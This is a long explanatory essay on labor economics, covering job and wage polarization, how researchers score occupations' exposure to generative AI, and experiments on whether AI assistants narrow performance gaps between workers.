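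Across Europe, the falling share of jobs in the middle is much better established than growth at the bottom. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, concluded in its *Employment Outlook 2020* that middle-skill occupations had lost share, while less-skilled ones had gained in many countries but not all. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, found in its *European Jobs Monitor 2015* that employment across the EU polarized unevenly between 2011 and 2014, growing strongly in well-paid jobs and slightly in the lowest-paid. Most individual countries either upgraded or polarized, but a significant minority downgraded, with growth tilted toward low-paid work. FEPS, a foundation linked to Europe's social democratic parties, used the occupational groups of Goos and colleagues in *Job polarisation has increased inequality across Western Europe* and found that polarization slowed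 after the 2000s.

Immigration may explain part of the variation in the growth of low-paid jobs. Oesch and Piccitto cite an earlier estimate that Hispanic immigrants filled two-thirds of the jobs created in the lowest tier of the US labor market in the 1990s. In Britain, arrivals from Eastern Europe after 2004 contributed to the growth of low-end service work. Automation may push people out of middle-paid jobs, but low-paid employment grows only if people are willing to do the work at the going wage, and the number of such people varied considerably across European countries.

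### Minimum wages, unions and trade

David Card and John DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, argued that the timing of the rise in wage inequality did not fit a technological explanation. Computers kept improving throughout the 1990s, yet overall wage inequality levelled off. Much of the earlier increase had come in the early 1980s, when the minimum wage was losing value. Congress kept it at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while inflation eroded about 30 percent of its purchasing power. On this view, the rise in inequality in the 1980s was a one-time event with a largely political cause. Card and DiNardo also pointed out that the pay gap between men and women narrowed in those years, which a general rise in the demand for skill does not explain.

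Autor and colleagues reply that overall inequality levelled off because two trends were offsetting each other. The gap between the top and the middle widened for 25 years, whether or not the minimum wage was losing value, and few people near the median earn the minimum. They accept that the minimum wage fits the lower half of the distribution up to 1987. But a falling minimum wage makes low-paid workers cheaper to hire, so low-wage jobs should have grown as a share of employment in the 1980s, but their share fell.

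This reply is convincing for the top half of the wage distribution but less so for the bottom half. In *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to US Wage Inequality over Three Decades*, Autor, Manning and Smith (2016) found that minimum wages reduced inequality in the lower half, though by much less than earlier estimates implied. The minimum wage therefore contributed to what happened to low-paid Americans in the 1980s, but it was probably not the largest factor.

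Unions mattered more for the middle. Between 1973 and 2007, membership among American men in private-sector jobs fell from 34 percent to 8 percent. In *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011) attributed between a fifth and a third of the growth in wage inequality to the decline of organized labor. The upper estimate assumes that strong unions had also held nonunion employers to fairer pay. Weaker unions could help polarize pay by lowering middle wages, but it is harder to see how they would remove middle-paid jobs, since employers normally want more of a kind of labor when its wages fall. Goos and colleagues concluded in a 2011 version of their paper that changes in wage-setting institutions had played little role in Europe's employment shift.

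Among the other explanations for job polarization, trade most closely resembles automation, because a firm that can write exact instructions for a job can give them to a machine or to a factory abroad. To measure how easily work could be moved abroad, Goos and colleagues read 460 news reports about European companies moving work to other countries, and could identify the affected occupations in 415 of them. One report described an Austrian plant that moved its seat-belt production to the Czech Republic and Poland. Across occupations, the correlation between how routine the work was and how easily a firm could move it abroad was 0.46, so the two causes overlap but can be partly separated. Goos and colleagues found that the automation of routine work was the most important factor in Europe and that offshoring contributed.

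Competition from Chinese imports sharply reduced employment in some parts of the United States. *The China Syndrome*, by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013), attributed about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to these imports. Two years later, *Untangling Trade and Technology*, by the same economists, compared the effects of trade and computerization. Commuting zones that competed with Chinese goods lost employment overall, especially among people without degrees. In zones with a lot of routine work, employment shifted out of middle-wage jobs, but there was no net loss of jobs. Since trade and computers affected employment differently, and often in different places, trade can't be the whole explanation for polarization.

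### Occupations and wages are not the same thing

Nearly all of this evidence sorts occupations by pay, and readers easily take it as evidence about workers' pay. Lawrence Mishel, John Schmitt and Heidi Shierholz objected to that inference in *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), a paper from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. People in the same occupation earn very different wages, so the mix of occupations can change a great deal without much effect on the distribution of pay.

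In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn (2019) found that 86 percent of the growth in US wage inequality between 1973 and 2018, measured by the variance of log hourly wages, took place within detailed occupations. The other 14 percent came from shifts between occupations and changes in occupations' average pay. Occupational averages also obscure most low-paid workers, since in 1983 only three of 330 occupations had an average wage at or below the 10th percentile.

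Hunt and Nunn sorted individual workers, rather than occupations, into four wage groups with boundaries fixed in inflation-adjusted terms. After 1973, the share of workers in the two middle groups fell and the share in the top group rose markedly. The share in the bottom group also fell slightly, whereas polarization requires it to rise.

Both kinds of chart can be right. Suppose 30 of 100 workers are in low-paid occupations, and they are the only workers who earn less than $15 an hour. Years later, 35 of 100 workers are in those occupations, but 10 of the 35 earn more than $15. The low-paid occupations have grown from 30 to 35 percent of employment, while the share of workers on low wages has fallen from 30 to 25 percent. Hunt and Nunn found something like this in the American data, where the proportion of low earners within low-paying occupations fell a great deal.

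The totals also hide how differently the shrinking middle affected men and women. Women moved up from 1982 onward, out of the bottom group and into the top one. Men moved down in the 1980s, when both upper groups shrank, then moved up slightly between 1992 and 2003 and hardly moved after that.

General wage growth lifts people over fixed boundaries even if nobody's relative position changes, so Hunt and Nunn also measured how far wages lay from the median. Wages above the median moved away from it almost continuously, while the gap below it changed little in comparison. This is close to what Autor and colleagues had found for the years after 1987. The two sides therefore disagree less about what happened to individual wages than about whether a widening top half and a stable bottom half count as polarization. By the strict definition they mostly don't, apart from the small gain at the bottom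 after 1987.

Their other objection goes deeper, because it concerns the occupation charts themselves. The US Census Bureau revises its list of occupations from time to time, and the revision of 2000 was so extensive that Hunt and Nunn think no conversion table can bridge it. If a new codebook moves some kitchen supervisors from a middling category to a low-paid one, the low-paid share jumps although nobody has changed jobs. Once they allowed for the break, the employment share of low-wage occupations trended upward only from 2002 to 2012. Computers and rising inequality both came much earlier, so they conclude that automation cannot have caused both the inequality and the polarization. In 2022 Hunt and Nunn published a revised version as *Has U.S. employment really polarized?*

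This objection has some good answers. Codebook changes apply to the whole country at once, so they do not readily explain why service jobs grew more in the commuting zones that had started with more routine work. The European results come from different surveys that use different codes. Hunt and Nunn themselves note that a growing proportion of workers without a college education work in low-wage occupations. Rising education shrank that group, which may have hidden its movement into lower-paid work.

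The economists most associated with polarization have weakened their claims about wages. Autor wrote in 2015 that "we would not generally expect these employment changes to culminate in wage polarization" unless labor markets were tight, because displaced workers compete for the low-paid jobs. The claim that routine, middle-paid occupations shrank is well supported. Economists dispute when low-paid occupations grew in the United States, and there is only weak evidence that changes in the job mix drove wage inequality.

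### The pattern broke up before ChatGPT

In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand (2016) found that American demand for cognitive work rose for decades but weakened from about 2000, even as the number of graduates kept growing. They argue that firms need many skilled people while building up a new technology and fewer once it is in place. For example, designing and installing a company's computer systems takes more engineers and managers than running them does.

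Graduates who could no longer find such work took lower-paid jobs. People without degrees then had to take even lower-paid jobs, and some left the labor force. This offers a different explanation for the growth of low-paid occupations after 2000, in which graduates displaced workers into these occupations, as did the automation of middle-paid jobs. It also fits Hunt and Nunn's dates for that growth, 2002 to 2012, better than the original theory does.

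Katz calculates that schooling rose by about 0.8 years per decade of birth among Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by only 0.27 years per decade among those born between 1951 and 1993. With the supply of graduates growing so slowly, steadily rising demand should have kept increasing their relative pay. But the college premium has been flat since 2015, which suggests that demand began growing more slowly well before language models could write usable reports.

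Deming, Ong and Summers found that low-paid jobs had also stopped gaining by then. A review of research on AI and jobs from Brookings, another Washington think tank, describes their figures as showing a "barbell pattern" in the 1990s and 2000s, and high-skill jobs growing fastest in 2016–2022. So those who date the start of polarization to the 1990s roughly agree with those who date it to 2002 about when it ended.

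Wages then moved in a direction none of the theories had predicted. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew (2023) found in *The Unexpected Compression* that pay rose much faster at the bottom than elsewhere after the pandemic, enough to undo about a third of the increase in the 90–10 gap since 1980. They attribute this faster growth to a shortage of workers. Young people without degrees could easily find better-paying employers and changed jobs more often, so employers had to compete for them. Low-wage workers gained more in states with tighter labor markets. Katz also finds that US wage inequality has narrowed modestly over the last decade, although it remains historically high.

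"Earlier computerization" therefore doesn't give AI a single pattern to repeat:

| United States | Employment by occupation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Growth rises steadily with skill | The top gains and the bottom loses, relative to the middle |
| 1990s | U-shaped, though Hunt and Nunn dispute the growth at the bottom | The top pulls away and the bottom gains slightly on the middle |
| 2000s | Growth at both ends, with weaker demand for cognitive work | The top pulls away and the bottom roughly keeps pace with the middle |
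| 2016–2022 | High-skill jobs grow fastest | The bottom gains quickly after 2020 |

Studies can disagree about AI's effect on polarization because they start from different years. Using the same figures for 2025, one could find AI "reversing polarization" since the 1990s while another finds it continuing a trend from 2016. The years just before generative AI are the fairest starting point, but they were unusual. Brookings reports that the mix of occupations changed more between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, though less than in the 1940s and 1950s, when Americans were leaving farms for factories and offices. The 2019–2024 period included the pandemic.

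Older kinds of automation also continued after 2022. In 2017 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne rated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations, and gave lower-paid occupations higher risk ratings on average. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared those ratings with American employment from 2019 to 2024. Occupations at high or moderate risk did worse than those at low risk, while occupations whose tasks suited Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, grew overall. Losses among low-paid workers in these years could therefore come from self-service tills and warehouse robots rather than language models.

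The wage compression could also make AI's effects harder to identify. Low-paid workers gained because employers were short of staff, and they could lose some of that gain when hiring slows. The 50–10 ratio would then rise just as AI was spreading through offices, and it would look as if AI had hurt the lowest-paid. To separate the effect of AI from that of slower hiring, a researcher would have to compare workers who face the same slack labor market but whose work is exposed to AI to different degrees. The Current Population Survey also adopted new occupation codes in January 2020, so a chart that spans that date can contain the same error that Hunt and Nunn found in the charts of the 1990s.

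## Which tasks and workers generative AI reaches

Researchers need to know whose work AI can do before they can separate its effect on jobs from that of slower hiring. Generative AI can do many cognitive tasks that earlier software could not, so it reaches well-paid professionals, whom computers had mostly helped. It also reaches clerical workers, who had already lost a good deal of work to computers. It does little physical work.

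### Learning from examples

People know more than they can tell, which kept earlier software out of nonroutine work. David Autor called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. An experienced clerk, for example, can see that a customer's email is sarcastic without being able to list the signs. Economists call this unstated know-how tacit knowledge.

A language model learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules for a task. It starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. In training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the numbers to make that word more likely. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text, including many complaints and the replies to them. They then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of the model's answers. After this training, the model can write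 a tactful reply to a sarcastic customer, even though its developers couldn't write out the rules for doing so.

Early chatbots could improvise, which earlier software mostly could not, but they made arithmetic mistakes that a simple program would have avoided. Developers fixed much of this by connecting models to ordinary software. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues observed in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) that GPT-4 on its own doesn't know what time it is, but "it's easy enough to give it a watch."

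An AI agent is a language model that runs other programs, checks the results and decides what to do next. An agent handling a disputed invoice can read the supplier's muddled email, trace the payment in the accounting software and write back. Earlier software could help only with tracing the payment.

At the end of 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents that work on their own for hours. In the report, the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent tool, took a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth for the median chat that produced a blog post or article.

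When Frey and Osborne rated occupations in 2017, they named three barriers to automation: perceiving and handling objects, creativity, and social intelligence. Broady and colleagues argue that technology has since lowered all three. They cite an experiment in which people found ChatGPT 3.5's jokes at least as funny as jokes by humans. Robots have also become better at handling irregular objects and recovering after dropping one. But the usual measures of exposure to generative AI cover language models and software, so a low score does not mean a job is safe from robots.

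### Scoring an occupation

Eloundou and colleagues built the most widely used of these measures from O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 separately placed tasks in three categories:

- E0: a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1: a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
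- E2: a language model alone could not do this, but software built on one could.

An occupation's exposure score is then

$$\beta = \frac{N_{E1} + 0.5\,N_{E2}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks in the occupation and $N_{E1}$ and $N_{E2}$ are the numbers in each exposed category. E2 tasks count for half because someone has to invest in the extra software first. Take an invented occupation, the coordinator of a veterinary clinic, with ten tasks:

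| Task | Category | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Write to pet owners | E1 | 1 |
| Summarize vets' notes for insurers | E1 | 1 |
| Write leaflets on care after surgery | E1 | 1 |
| Book appointments | E2 | 0.5 |
| Match payments to bills | E2 | 0.5 |
| Check insurance claims | E2 | 0.5 |
| Update patient records | E2 | 0.5 |
| Receive animals at the front desk | E0 | 0 |
| Hold animals during examinations | E0 | 0 |
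| Restock medicines | E0 | 0 |

The total is 5 out of 10, so β is 0.5. Counting only the E1 tasks gives a lower bound of 0.3, and counting the E2 tasks in full gives an upper bound of 0.7. Eloundou and colleagues give double weight in some calculations to tasks that O\*NET marks as core to the occupation. If the seven office tasks were core and the three physical ones were not, β would rise to 0.59.

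Across occupations, the human raters' average β was 0.30, between a lower bound of 0.14 and an upper bound of 0.46. About 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with more than half exposed. Since the ratings were made in 2023, developers have built much of the software the raters had to imagine, so the upper bound is probably now the better guide to what AI can do.

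The ratings are also rough. GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same one of the three categories about two-thirds of the time, and few of those raters had done the jobs they rated. They often judged general activities rather than particular tasks. Casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions," for example, but the cashier hands over money in person and the merchant works entirely on a computer. Barbers had fairly high exposure scores because the scoring gave no extra weight to a job's most important tasks.

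### Measuring what people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index starts from conversations with Claude instead of job descriptions. A classifier matches each conversation to a task, and the task to the occupation that usually involves it, which may not be the user's own. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of users, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other kinds of work.

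The index also divides conversations into automation and augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the person hands over a whole task, as in "translate this document," or only sends the result back for changes. It counts as augmentation if the person and the model work through the task together. In the September 2025 index, automation made up 77 percent of business use through Anthropic's programming interface, which lets a company's own software call the model, and about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai, the chat website.

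Augmentation has since risen slightly, reaching 53 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, a trade-press article. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation also rose slightly in business traffic.

These labels describe how people work with Claude, not whether workers lose tasks. If a shopkeeper has Claude translate a letter that would otherwise have stayed untranslated, the index counts this as automation, although nobody has lost work. If a programmer works closely with Claude and gets twice as much done, the index counts this as augmentation, even if the firm then hires one fewer programmer.

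*Working with AI* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, used 200,000 Copilot conversations from January to September 2024 to give each occupation an "applicability score." The score is based on how often people used Copilot for the occupation's activities and how often Copilot succeeded. Computer and mathematical work, sales, and administrative support scored high, because they consist largely of creating, gathering and passing on information.

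In March 2026, Anthropic researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined the two approaches in a measure called "observed exposure." It considers both what a model could do in theory and what people already do with Claude, and gives more weight to automated and work-related use. The gap between theory and practice was large. *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*, a news summary, puts computer and mathematical occupations at 94 percent in theory and 33 percent in observed use.

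### Exposure by pay, education and sex

In the 2023 ratings, exposure rises with the preparation a job requires, then levels off. The average β was 0.06 in occupations that need at most three months' preparation, such as dishwashing, and 0.26 in those that need one or two years. It peaked at 0.47 in occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, such as graphic design, and was 0.43 in those that require more, such as law. Occupations entered through an apprenticeship averaged only 0.04, despite a median income of about $56,000. Exposure therefore depends on whether the work is done at a desk as well as on pay.

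The Copilot data show a much weaker link with pay. The correlation between an occupation's applicability score and its wage was 0.13, so pay accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in scores. The calculation weights occupations by employment, and sales and office support employ millions of people on modest pay.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to score how automatable each task is in principle, rather than with current models. The index is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Tasks score higher if people vary a lot in how well they do them, as in mathematics, and if plenty of digital examples exist. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least.

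Eloundou and colleagues found less exposure in jobs that depend on science and critical thinking. Their raters were judging GPT-4-era models, so this is probably now one of the most outdated findings.

Women are more likely than men to work in the most exposed occupations, according to Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the observed-exposure study. The summary also describes workers in those occupations as older, more educated and better paid. Yet women made up only 12 percent of the users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their Claude sessions. They also delegated whole tasks about 7 percentage points less often than men in similar occupations.

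### Clerical workers and the newly exposed

Generative AI overlaps with only one half of routine work. Eloundou and colleagues compared their human ratings with the routine-task scores that Acemoglu and Autor had used in 2011, while holding pay and several other measures of technology constant. An occupation with one standard deviation more routine *cognitive* work had a β about 0.04 higher. One standard deviation more routine *manual* work went with a β about 0.11 lower. The two waves therefore affect four broad groups differently:

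| Kind of work | Earlier computers and machines | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical and administrative | Took over many tasks | High exposure |
| Assembly and machine operation | Took over many tasks | Low exposure |
| Professional, technical and managerial | Mostly made workers more productive | High exposure |
| Cleaning, personal care and building trades | Had little effect | Low exposure |

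The newly exposed workers are mostly professionals. The human raters gave β scores above 0.8 to writers, interpreters and public relations specialists. Earlier software could store, format and send these workers' output but could not produce it.

Clerical workers are affected by both earlier computerization and generative AI because AI can do much of the work that earlier software left to them. After computers took over filing and adding up, the remaining clerks read unclear letters, answered questions and chased missing forms. GPT-4 rated more than 95 percent of correspondence clerks' tasks as exposed to a language model without additional software. Clerks are also the main reason AI could shrink middle-paid employment again, even though average exposure is higher among professionals.

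Clerical workers may also find it harder than professionals to recover if they lose their jobs. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations on "adaptive capacity," which combines workers' savings, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, how many similar jobs are nearby, and how many of the workers are 55 or older. Age matters because older workers find it harder to get another job. In one study Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be reemployed than those aged 35 to 44.

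Exposure to AI and the capacity to adapt to job loss tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software development and law. But 6.1 million workers, about 4 percent of the workforce, had high exposure and were in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Most had clerical or administrative jobs, and 86 percent were women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. The largest groups were 2.5 million office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants.

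These workers are more common in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois. Their share of local employment ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 percent, so no metropolitan area depends on them the way some towns depended on a factory. A secretary who loses a job may therefore find other employers nearby.

The estimates work best for isolated layoffs, which most of the underlying studies examined. A payroll clerk's skills transfer easily to other office jobs, which helps if one employer closes but helps much less if AI reduces demand for all of those jobs at once. Manning and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is most serious for clerical workers because their nearest alternatives are often exposed too. Scores for whole occupations also don't show large differences between workers, such as a young clerk with savings and an older one without.

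### Who uses AI at work

AI use at work has spread quickly. Manning and Aguirre cite a US study in which the share of workers using language models rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 38 percent a year later. In a review of recent surveys, between 84 and 97 percent of programmers used AI, compared with 22 percent of people in public service roles. Adoption looks lower among firms, and Brookings cites a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than a fifth of American firms used AI in any capacity. Worker and firm rates can differ because employees often use AI without a company-wide system, and because a large firm counts only once no matter how many people it employs.

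Workers' actual use of AI follows their occupation's predicted exposure fairly closely, with a correlation of about 0.67 reported by Manning and Aguirre. Because exposure generally rises with education and, less consistently, with pay, workers with degrees and good salaries are probably the heaviest users. This is consistent with Anthropic's data on tasks, where work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computing as conversations about tasks from the worst-paid third.

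Conversations about better-paid tasks had about one and a half times as many turns as those about lower-paid tasks, and Claude wrote about a third more in each, which looks more like augmentation than replacement. Pharmacists' tasks are one exception to the pattern, as they used only about a twentieth as much computing as those of statistical assistants, who earn far less. The gap in use may also be narrowing, because Anthropic's newest users bring tasks from lower-paid work.

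### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because what AI can do differs from what people use it for. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. AI may be less useful for clerical work than raters supposed, or offices may have been slow to adopt it. Some of the work may also not show up in chats. When a company connects Claude to its invoicing system, no clerk opens a chat window. Anthropic's September 2025 figures show more office and administrative work in business traffic than on Claude.ai.

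Usage data also over-represent people who like using AI. About 30 percent of Anthropic's survey respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4 percent of American workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) found that reweighting usage-based estimates to match the actual workforce shrank them by 42 to 93 percent. They also argue that usage data capture augmentation among current users better than they capture the replacement of workers elsewhere.

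Frequent use doesn't guarantee good results. When Anthropic adjusted for how often Claude succeeded and how important each task was, the ranking of occupations by exposure changed. Claude could do much of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. It succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer.

Measures based on different methods can disagree even more. Schaal cites a correlation of only 0.31 between an older index built from patents and one built from AI benchmarks. Newer measures agree better. Schaal's own measure has a correlation of 0.72 with the one from Eloundou and colleagues, although both use AI models to rate O\*NET tasks and could share the same errors. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, used five measures from four papers and reached similar conclusions about the labor market with each. The choice of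 measure therefore matters more for claims about particular occupations than for comparisons between broad groups.

### Why exposure does not predict job loss

Manning and Aguirre describe exposure as often necessary for AI to displace workers, but not sufficient, so even a perfect exposure score would not predict job losses. Employers still have to adopt the technology, and regulations or customers may require a person to check the work. The productivity effect may also increase demand for the work. Broady and colleagues found that both employment and pay grew in the occupations best suited to Copilot.

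The veterinary coordinator's β of 0.5 does not indicate whether clinics would employ fewer coordinators. Suppose the three physical tasks take 24 hours of a 40-hour week and the seven office tasks take 16. If AI halves the time spent on office work, each coordinator saves 8 hours a week. A clinic with five coordinators could then manage with four, or it could keep all five and treat more animals.

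## Whether AI narrows skill gaps between people doing the same task

The veterinary example assumed that AI saves every coordinator the same amount of time, but experiments rarely find that. In most of the early ones, weaker workers gained more than stronger ones, so the performance gap between them narrowed. This narrowing, called skill compression, would set AI apart from earlier computers, which mostly helped people who already did skilled work. Later studies, however, found that some people gained little from AI or did worse with it, and these were often the less skilled workers.

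### Experiments with early tools

The best-known study is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, a model from 2020, suggested replies that the agents could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the study could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it.

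With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Those in the bottom fifth by earlier performance gained 36 percent, while those in the top fifth had no measurable gain. The best agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their cases and had slightly less satisfied customers. Newcomers started at about 1.8 problems an hour and reached 2.5 in two months with the tool, compared with eight to ten months without it.

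Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the best agents' methods to weaker agents, while the best agents had little to learn because they already worked that way. Consistent with this, weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of stronger agents. Agents who had used the assistant for a few months also kept some of their improvement during software outages, handling chats faster than they had before getting it, although outages were rare and the estimate is noisy.

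Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomized access to an AI assistant among agents who handle returns and refunds on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. This avoided a problem with the earlier comparison, in which managers chose who got the tool first. The weakest agents again gained most, in both speed and customer ratings. Agents in the top fifth received lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back within three days with the same problem. Agents handle several chats at once, and the best agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant.

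The gap between agents at Alibaba therefore narrowed partly because the best agents got worse. On average, the assistant also had no clear effect on how many customers had to come back, so it narrowed the gap in how pleasant the service was more than the gap in whether it solved the customer's problem. The paper is recent, but it analyzes an old tool, which Alibaba built in 2023.

Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT on writing a few months after its release in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They paid 444 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, to do two short assignments such as a press release or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT for the second assignment. That group finished it in 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the others, and earned an average grade of 4.5 out of 7,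 compared with 3.8. The graders worked in the same occupations and did not know who had used AI.

Without ChatGPT, people who wrote well the first time tended to write well again, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two grades. With ChatGPT, the correlation was only 0.25. Weaker writers' grades rose, while stronger writers kept their grades and finished sooner. ChatGPT therefore narrowed the gap in quality much more than the gap in speed.

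ChatGPT probably didn't make anyone a better writer. Of the participants with access to it, 68 percent said they submitted its first answer unedited, and the group's grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. The gap between participants narrowed largely because many of them submitted work written by the same program.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the third well-known experiment, in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) were given either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to using it. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. One set of 18 tasks concerned inventing and marketing a new shoe. Consultants with AI completed 12 percent more of these tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced better answers. The half who had done worse on an initial test improved by about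 43 percent, and the other half by 17 percent.

Those last two figures probably overstate how much AI narrowed the gap. They compare consultants' scores on an initial test without AI to their scores on later tasks with AI. Consultants who scored in the bottom half only because they did unusually badly on the first test would have improved even without AI. Noy and Zhang avoided this problem by comparing people who had ChatGPT with people who did not.

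In another BCG task, consultants had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. About 84 percent of consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60 and 71 percent in the two groups with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier," because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on either side of it. A current model might well solve this case, but people still have to recognize when a fluent answer is wrong, which can be difficult even for specialists working in their own field, as these consultants were.

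### The gap between education groups

Firms tend to hire people with similar qualifications, so experiments inside one firm compare workers who are much alike. BCG accepts about 1 percent of applicants, and even the weaker half of its consultants would rank above average almost anywhere else. The race between education and technology is about a much wider gap, between people with and without higher education.

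In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) measured the productivity gap between more and less educated adults. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The 520 people in the less educated group had a high school diploma and had completed less than half of any further degree. The other 654 had completed more than half of one.

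Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store, with an attached report containing text, a chart and a table. The participant had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, and good answers earned up to about $18 in supermarket gift cards. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant that already had the report loaded and was based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

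Everyone then answered a few questions about the same problem without the assistant. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, with the less educated group without AI set at zero:

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up, no AI at any point | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
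| Follow-up, after using AI for the task | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

A gap of 0.548 standard deviations would put the average more educated person ahead of about 71 percent of the less educated group if scores followed a bell curve. AI closed three-quarters of that gap, and the rest could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI also did far better than more educated people without it. With AI, the share who found the cause of the problem rose from 50 to 84 percent among the less educated and from 65 to 88 percent among the more educated.

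Most of the narrowing of the gap disappeared when participants no longer had the AI assistant. In the follow-up, less educated people who had used AI did somewhat better than those who had not, so using it had not left them worse off. The gap between the education groups was 0.200 instead of 0.300, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that it had narrowed. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the improvement learning, because participants were answering questions about a problem they had just worked on instead of solving a new one.

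Among participants who asked for a lot of help, those who spent more time on the task and those who spent less did about equally well on it, so a manager who saw only the finished emails could not have told the two groups apart. On the follow-up, those who had spent more time scored 0.73 and those who had spent less scored 0.07. The researchers did not assign how long people worked, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

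A small gap may have remained because the two groups used the assistant differently. In the chat logs, both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61 percent of the parts of the task. But the more educated people gave the assistant more detailed guidance, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's text straight into their answers.

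The result looks fairly solid for this task. Around 13 percent of the people without the assistant seem to have used some other AI anyway, which would make the assistant's measured benefit too small. Another AI model graded the answers and might have favored AI prose, but two economics students graded a tenth of them by hand and agreed closely with it. A more serious limitation is that participants received the questions in the boss's email and everything needed to answer them in the report, and few jobs are that well defined. Equal performance also doesn't necessarily lead to more equal pay, because pay depends partly on how many people can now do the work.

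### Where stronger users gained more

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom received a business assistant built on GPT-4 and chose for themselves what to ask it. The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. It made owners whose businesses had been doing badly do nearly 10 percent worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it.

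Identical advice can widen a gap. Suppose an assistant gives every owner the same ten suggestions, of which five would each add $100 to monthly profit and five would each subtract $100, and every owner tries five. An owner who picks four good ones and one bad one gains $300. An owner who picks two good ones and three bad ones loses $100. If the first owner was already earning more, the gap between their monthly profits grows by $400.

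In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found that gains from ChatGPT depended on skill in using AI. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent on the final exam, and the other group averaged 48 percent. Students who were good at writing prompts and at filtering and checking the answers gained significantly more from ChatGPT, but those with high grades or more prior knowledge did not.

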